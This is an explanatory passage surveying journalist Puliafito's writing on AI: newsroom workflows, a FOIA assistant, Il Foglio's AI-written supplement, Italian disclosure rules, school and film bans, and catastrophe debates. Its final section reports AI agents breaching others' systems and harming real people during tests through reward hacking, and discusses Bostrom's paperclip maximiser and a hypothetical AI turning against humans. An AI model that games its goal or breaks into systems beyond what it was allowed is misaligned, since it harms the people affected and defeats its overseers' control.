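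The way he uses ChatGPT himself, which he described in the same interview, makes this easier to reconcile:

1. He starts with a subject he already knows, tells the program what he wants to write, makes an outline and asks whether anything is missing.
2. Once he has a text, he pastes it in and asks about gaps in the logic. He also uses the program to simplify sentences and correct typing errors.
3. He has it turn the finished work into summaries, bullet points and threads for Twitter, and revise posts for Facebook and LinkedIn.
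4. He checks everything before it goes out.

On this approach, he does the thinking first and the social media work last, which takes little of his time. He says the software saves him from repeating the thinking for every format. He advises against asking it to write an article from nothing, because of "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence. He says AI gives "superpowers" to someone who already knows the subject. That need for prior knowledge limits its use in newsrooms, where reporters often write about things they learned of that morning and are less likely to notice a mistake.

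Fact-checking needs more than this routine. Puliafito introduces that lesson by pointing to the spread of misinformation and disinformation, which he says makes checking more vital than ever. He considers language models very good at finding paragraphs that contradict each other. But a consistent article can still be wrong, so somebody has to check it against a document, a witness or a picture. In April 2025 he returned to the subject in The Fix with an article on AI-generated images, geolocation and chronolocation, the last two being methods for working out where and when a picture was taken.

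### FOIAbot

On 1 May 2025 The Fix published Puliafito's article *FOIAbot*, about building an AI assistant for public records requests. The name comes from the Freedom of Information Act, the American law that lets anyone ask the federal government for unreleased documents. Many countries have similar laws, and Slow News had already used a request to obtain the pollution data for Portoscuso.

One of Norway's largest newspapers has an assistant with almost the same name, FOIA Bot, and its workings are a good example of what such a tool can do. Nieman Lab, quoted in beSpacific's *Newsrooms on wrestling accurate answers out of AI*, describes how it helps Erlend Ofte Arntsen, a reporter who has filed requests in the hundreds by one count:

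1. Arntsen asks a public body for documents, and it sends back a refusal. This is where the bot comes in.
2. The bot drafts a reply. It has access to the whole of Norway's freedom of information law and to 75 templates of similar responses from the Norwegian Press Association.
3. Arntsen has an argument in legal language without having to write it from scratch, and more time for reporting.

The bot can draw on the law and the templates, which are more reliable than a model's general knowledge. This should reduce the risk that it invents a legal rule, but it can still choose the wrong one. Before sending the reply, a person has to check that the cited provision exists and answers the authority's reason for refusing, that the draft describes the original request correctly, and that the template suits the case. Puliafito's rule against passing on unchecked ChatGPT output is especially important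 here, because a bad legal argument gives an official an easy reason to refuse again.

Tools that save reporters time can also create more work for public offices. In the United States, federal FOIA requests nearly doubled in five years to 1.5 million in 2024, while the number of officials handling them stayed the same, according to CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026). The magazine attributes part of the increase to automated systems funded by right-wing money. A bot that helps one reporter contest a refusal creates far less work than software that files requests in bulk, but both take up the same officials' time.

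## His public views on AI in newsrooms, regulation and warnings of catastrophe

Puliafito publishes most of his opinions on AI in Internazionale's newsletter Artificiale and in columns that ran on the weekly's website almost every week in the spring of 2026. In November 2023, VareseNews described his position as a "third way" between Luddites who want to smash the machines and people who welcome any new technology without question. He has largely kept to that position, which puts him at odds with many people, including a newspaper that had software write a whole supplement.

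### Il Foglio AI

On 18 March 2025 Il Foglio, a small daily known for conservative commentary, launched Il Foglio AI, a four-page edition written entirely by software, as a month-long experiment. Each edition was to have about 22 articles and three editorials. The paper's journalists would ask the questions and supervise the results without signing the texts. Claudio Cerasa, the paper's editor since 2015, presented the project on TG1, one of Italy's main television news programmes. The paper defended it as a practical test to take AI from a "gaseous" state of theory to a "solid" one.

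In *Il Foglio AI and the automation of opinion journalism*, which The Fix published that April, Puliafito checked several of the supplement's articles. One gave no source for its figure that 70% of creators on OnlyFans, a subscription site, produce adult content, which he found was a rough estimate. Another blamed #MeToo for the "death of courtship" without evidence, and he found none in the academic literature. The supplement also ran an imaginary letter from the physicist Carlo Rovelli and an invented meeting between Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and two of her ministers, with made-up quotes. Italian papers have long printed *retroscena*, reconstructions of private political conversations that rarely explain how the reporter knows what was said. Puliafito considered the practice questionable even when people did it, and thought that handing it to a machine removed any chance of holding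 someone accountable.

He used AI tools for this checking, and one of his tests was weak. He asked ChatGPT whether "woke" and cancel culture exist, and got a more balanced answer than the supplement's article on political correctness. But he had asked a neutral question, while the paper wanted a provocative column. One of the supplement's articles named ChatGPT as its author. If that was true, similar software produced both texts and much of the difference came from the instructions, which supports his view that the fault was editorial.

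He concluded, more harshly, that Il Foglio had become so predictable in style that a machine could replicate it with very little human help. According to the supplement, journalists and engineers had met for weeks, but he thought a set of rules and a good sample of articles would have been enough. FOIAbot, which has to get the law right, had taken him about 40 hours. But a good imitation is poor evidence of predictability, because language models can also copy very original writers. It mostly shows that the original has a recognisable style. The lack of any reporting is much better evidence for his case.

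Giuliano Ferrara, the paper's founder, also responded to that, writing that Il Foglio "has always snobbishly not given a damn about data or even news". This is candid, and people don't buy the paper for scoops, but readers of an opinion paper still expect its quotes from ministers to be real.

Public money also helps fund Il Foglio. Puliafito cites the media analyst Lelio Simi, who put the paper's 2022 income at about 1.7 million euros from print sales and 968,000 from digital subscriptions. The state gave it 2.08 million that year, or roughly 78 cents for every euro from readers. In 2023 the subsidy was almost 2.1 million, the eleventh largest for any Italian newspaper, and the total since 1997 exceeds 66 million. Italy pays these subsidies to keep a variety of voices in the press, and a supplement that imitates the paper's existing voice does not add to that variety.

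Puliafito complained that the paper had not explained how it checked accuracy, "if at all". Pompili, a journalist at Il Foglio, told the Australian broadcaster SBS that management had so far blocked one article, about hate crimes in Europe, for which the AI could not find enough examples. So there was some checking, but a single rejection at 22 articles an edition suggests it was not strict. SBS also quoted TJ Thomson of RMIT University, who said research does not show that audiences want journalism produced entirely by AI.

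### The Order's rule on disclosure

Il Foglio did at least tell its readers what it was doing. Since June 2025 the Order of Journalists, the professional body that keeps the register of Italian journalists, has required all its members to do the same. Article 19 of its new code of conduct covers AI, and Puliafito examined it in The Fix's *How Italy's journalists' association is regulating AIs* (2025) two months before it took effect. He summarises it as three principles:

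- AI cannot replace the journalist's own work.
- Journalists must explicitly declare when and how they used AI, and they remain fully responsible for the content.
- Using AI does not release anyone from the duty to verify facts and sources.

He agreed with all of this and called the rule a much-needed first step, but he objected that nobody could tell what counted as using AI. A reporter might correct grammar with Grammarly, transcribe an interview with Pinpoint or summarise a report with Gemini. The article does not specify which of these to declare, or whether a note at the bottom of a story is enough.

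He put the question to two officials of the Order, who gave different answers. Gianluca Amadori, a councillor involved in drafting the rule, thought journalists should cite the tools they use for research, synthesis or translation in every piece, just as they cite sources. Carlo Bartoli, the Order's president, said the rule was specifically about generative AI and applied when journalists use it to produce text, images, audio or anything else. A reporter who had an interview translated by software and then wrote the article unaided would have to declare it under Amadori's reading, but might well not have to under Bartoli's. This disagreement between officials responsible for the rule is the best evidence for Puliafito's criticism.

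Bartoli defended the code by saying that AI changes so quickly that any detailed description is out of date by the time someone writes it down. That is a good reason to keep examples out of the code, but the Order could still publish them separately and revise them every year. This would meet much of Puliafito's demand for practical examples, a shared glossary and templates.

Puliafito also objected that the rule puts the burden on individual journalists, although publishers and newsroom leaders decide which systems to install. He feared that it could become "a disciplinary trap for freelancers and staffers". Amadori replied that the Order has power only over its members and can only make recommendations to publishers. But editors are members too, so the rule binds some of the people who make these decisions, though not owners who want to cut costs. Amadori also pointed out that the journalists'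 union had made AI a non-negotiable issue in its contract talks.

At the end of the article, Puliafito tried to follow the rule himself. He had built a personal assistant from dozens of his own articles, and he used it to test ideas, draft pitches, find gaps in the logic and polish his English. He admitted he could not say exactly how many ways he had used it in that piece. His note runs to several paragraphs but doesn't identify which sentences the software shaped. A reporter on a deadline has little chance of disclosing AI use precisely if someone as willing as Puliafito could not.

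Pina Debbi, deputy editor of the television news programme Tg La7, ran an anonymous questionnaire that 1,370 Italian journalists answered. According to 9colonne's *AI in journalism widely used rarely declared*, she found that "everyone uses AI without saying so, almost as if it were a crime". This supports Puliafito's remark that journalists already use AI, so the question is how, but it also shows why the Order wanted a duty to disclose.

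Bartoli accepted that disclosure was not enough. He said Il Foglio AI had been open about its method but still wasn't journalism, because an article takes research and verification. He was still president in November 2025, when he discussed the new code at the festival covered in VareseNews' *L'intelligenza artificiale non può sostituire il giornalista* (2025).

The rule depends on someone checking. In *Come faremo con le intelligenze artificiali?*, Puliafito (2024) had described expert supervision as one of the ways people reassure themselves when they fear being replaced, though he thought it desirable wherever machines can make mistakes. In a newsroom, that reassurance lasts only as long as the publisher pays someone to check. Puliafito saw a bigger threat in the mass production of underpaid articles for clicks, which he had attacked at Slow News.

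### Bans in film and in schools

He has less patience with people who want to keep AI out altogether. Internazionale's summary of his 27 May 2026 column describes the two camps in the film industry as playing the familiar roles of innovators at any cost and cautious traditionalists.

In Italy the traditionalists have had some support from the state. The film tax credit rules contain provisions on generative AI, and the culture ministry's *Criteri interpretativi in merito all'applicazione delle disposizioni in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (April 2025) explains how it will apply them. The ministry also cited these criteria in its 2025 call for grants for screenplays and productions. Its general position is that human creativity must stay above the machine, according to *La creatività nell'era dell'IA*, CinemaItaliano.info's report from the Venice festival.

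WGI, the Italian screenwriters' union, is stricter. It objected when Rai Cinema Channel became media partner of a contest for short films written with the help of chatbots. According to CinemaItaliano.info's *In disaccordo sul sostegno da parte di Rai Cinema Channel*, the union found it unacceptable that Rai Cinema, which receives state and television licence fee money, could buy and distribute work generated by AI.

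In his column of 7 October 2026, *Un pappagallo dopato che si specchia* ("A doped parrot looking in the mirror"), Puliafito discusses the comparison between writing with AI and doping in sport. He thinks it is useful because it makes everyone ask where legitimate help ends, but he says the line will always be a convention, like the list of banned substances. He also objects that the comparison assumes a clean, natural performance that needs protecting, when writing has always involved editors, proofreaders and translators. In his view, it also draws attention to the cheat and away from whoever writes the rules or is privileged enough to break them without getting caught.

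This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI makes a text impure, but it does not address the union's complaint, which is about public money. Editors and translators earn a living by helping writers, and a government can reasonably decide to spend its film budget on them even if it has no view on whether AI makes a text impure.

Puliafito's argument is stronger when applied to schools. In *Parlare delle ia per prendercele*, published on 15 October 2026, he reports what a teacher at a vocational school told Internazionale's festival in Ferrara. Her classroom has no devices, and the school's wifi automatically blocks any search to do with AI. Pupils whose parents pay for the most advanced systems hand in polished work full of maps and research. Those with the free version of ChatGPT on their phones can do much less, and she has to grade whatever each pupil hands in. The ban therefore leaves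 the advantage some pupils have at home untouched, and it stops the others from catching up at school, the only place they could have done so.

Pupils would not learn how to use the software or when to doubt it if a school set all graded work in class, on paper, though this would make the marks fairer. At the festival, twelve groups from local schools spent three hours trying to provoke language models into mistakes and discrimination. One pupil, a water polo player, asked Google's Gemini to explain a penalty shot and spotted errors in the answer. When he uploaded the federation's rules to another Google program, NotebookLM, it answered correctly. Another group asked for pictures of a farm labourer, and every picture showed a Black man.

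Lorenzo Redaelli, who ran the exercise, had also spent four years at a technical school in Aversa, near Caserta, where each pupil wrote a novel with AI and kept a diary of how they used it. He assessed mainly the diary and replaced tests and marks with continuous feedback. One girl's novel reached 420 pages. The class sounds very good, but it requires a teacher with a great deal of time and pupils with access to a computer. The vocational teacher had asked what she could do with the resources state schools have now, which she described as "nothing".

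### The words for AI

The October column on metaphors is about how people close down discussion. The phrase "stochastic parrot", which Gatti rejected in the preface to the 2023 book, comes from a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Puliafito thinks the phrase captures the role of probability well. But researchers have since found internal representations and emergent behaviours in language models, which he writes make the phrase less and less true. Hardly anyone remembers that the original article also dealt with environmental impact and prejudice in the data.

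He sees similar problems with the alternatives. "Hallucination" suggests a fault in the system, but the same mechanism produces both right and wrong answers. In 2024, three philosophers proposed "bullshit", meaning speech that is indifferent to the truth. He finds this more precise, but thinks it attributes an attitude to something that has none and implies that the machines are useless. The writer Ted Chiang's "blurry jpeg of the web" explains why approximate answers look right, but it makes a model sound like a hard disk full of faded copies. Models do sometimes keep training data word for word, though Puliafito calls this an exception.

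The column is more careful than his 2023 book, in which he described the machines as kind. The summary of his 3 June 2026 column on research into simulated emotions is similarly careful, stating that AI systems feel nothing but that emotions sometimes seem to influence their answers. The distinction matters in the argument about catastrophe because a system does not need feelings to do damage.

### Warnings of catastrophe

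Puliafito distrusts AI company leaders who warn of catastrophe. In a podcast interview summarised in VareseNews' *L'AI dai guru alle persone comuni* (2025), he said that they constantly ask for more money, more energy and "zero rules" while warning that a general AI "will kill us all". He thought this contradiction made them harder to trust, especially when they talked about a moratorium, which large companies could get around. He wanted people to judge the tools separately from their makers.

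This is a fair reason to distrust the companies, but it is little evidence of how dangerous AI is. An executive may exaggerate a risk to attract investors, or may keep building something dangerous because competitors will build it anyway. His doubt about moratoriums also applies more widely than he may want. The real problem is enforcement, since a company that can evade a pause can evade most other rules.

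Feltri, one of his fellow columnists, is just as sceptical of appeals. In July 2026 thousands of economists signed a statement, organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, calling for urgent action on AI's effects on the economy. In *Fermare l'ia?*, Feltri (2026) complained that the signatories could agree only on generalities and predicted that the statement would achieve nothing, like a similar appeal in 2023. He expects democratic politics to decide, and sees the start of that in protests against data centres.

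Puliafito often attributes fear of AI to something other than the technology itself. According to Internazionale's summaries, he argued on 20 May 2026 that people need to know the technology so that it doesn't frighten them, and on 10 June that students who protested during executives' graduation speeches were really protesting against a society that offered them no prospects. He may be right about the students, but the first argument is harder to defend because some of the most worried people know the technology extremely well. One is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, whose concerns Puliafito covered in 2024.

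His fullest treatment is *Come sopravvivere all'apocalisse artificiale* ("How to survive the artificial apocalypse"), published on 22 September 2026. It opens with two examples of zombies being used to prepare for emergencies. In 2011 the United States Strategic Command released a plan for fighting zombies, which young officers had written as a planning exercise. The same year, the American public health agency used a zombie pandemic to persuade people to store water, food and medicine before the hurricane season. This was useful even if nobody believed in zombies. Puliafito points out that forecasting and prevention are two of the four functions of civil protection, a field he knew from L'Aquila.

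He argues that debate about AI has produced plenty of alarm and little of this kind of preparation. He is particularly scornful of *p(doom)*, the probability someone assigns to an AI apocalypse. He calls it a bet that depends on the speaker and their mood, because no formula or real data lies behind it. Estimates range from zero to 99.99%.

He is right that the number is not a measurement. But people have to make rough judgements about events that have never happened, and such a wide range of estimates suggests that the risk is unknown, not that it is low. His own example also counts against his argument, because if officers can plan for zombies without believing in them, governments can prepare for an AI disaster without agreeing on its probability.

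Unlike the people he criticises in the same column, he thinks the biggest problems are the concentration of power and the use of AI for autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and decisions about people's lives. He concedes that something changed in the summer of 2026, when AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, showed they could break into computer systems. In July, OpenAI's models breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A month later, Anthropic's risk report cited a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a model engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations.

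Puliafito stresses that the models had been told to pass a test and had not rebelled against their makers. They followed that instruction literally and used the easiest way to meet the goal. Researchers call this "reward hacking", and laboratories have documented it for years.

That description is accurate, but it is much less reassuring than he makes it sound. Two months earlier, in *Le intelligenze artificiali che hackerano tutto si possono fermare?* (2026), he had retold a 2003 thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine whose only task is to make as many paperclips as possible buys metal, builds factories, and goes on to convert the Earth and then more and more of the universe. Puliafito explained that it does this out of consistency with its task, without malice. The people who fear a catastrophe were therefore worried about a system that pursues a goal literally by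 whatever route works, with no need for it to rebel. Puliafito describes the summer's incidents in the same way.

Bostrom's machine has unlimited abilities and unlimited access to resources, while the agents in the 2026 incidents had neither. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly that gap will close, and whether people will learn to control such systems first. Il Post's *L'intelligenza artificiale potrebbe ucciderci tutti?* (2026) judged that the possibility was still far off, but expected more discussion of it as AI becomes more powerful and autonomous. Even if agents are still far less capable than Bostrom's machine, the gap could close soon, since Puliafito's own account of what agents can do changed in a single summer.

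Puliafito describes a scenario in which an AI model asked to solve the climate crisis decides that humans are the problem. He calls this science fiction but adds that "we can't rule it out", and jokes that the model might blame billionaires and capitalism instead. He objects to a debate that swings between catastrophe and salvation because he thinks it leaves people unable to see what they should demand from the technology.

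His own demands are mostly about control. In July he called for the skills to contain machines capable of coordinated cyberattacks, and said decisions should not be left to private companies. On 1 May he urged people to take possession of the technology so that it does not dominate them. In an April column he wanted to rethink institutions and global imbalances of power before anyone wrote universal rules for AI. That order is a problem because reforming global institutions takes decades, and AI agents were breaking into other people's systems within three months of the column.

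Many people who fear an AI catastrophe would agree with him that companies should not make these decisions alone. Public control does not guarantee safety either, since the behaviour cited in Anthropic's report occurred during a test conducted by a government institute.
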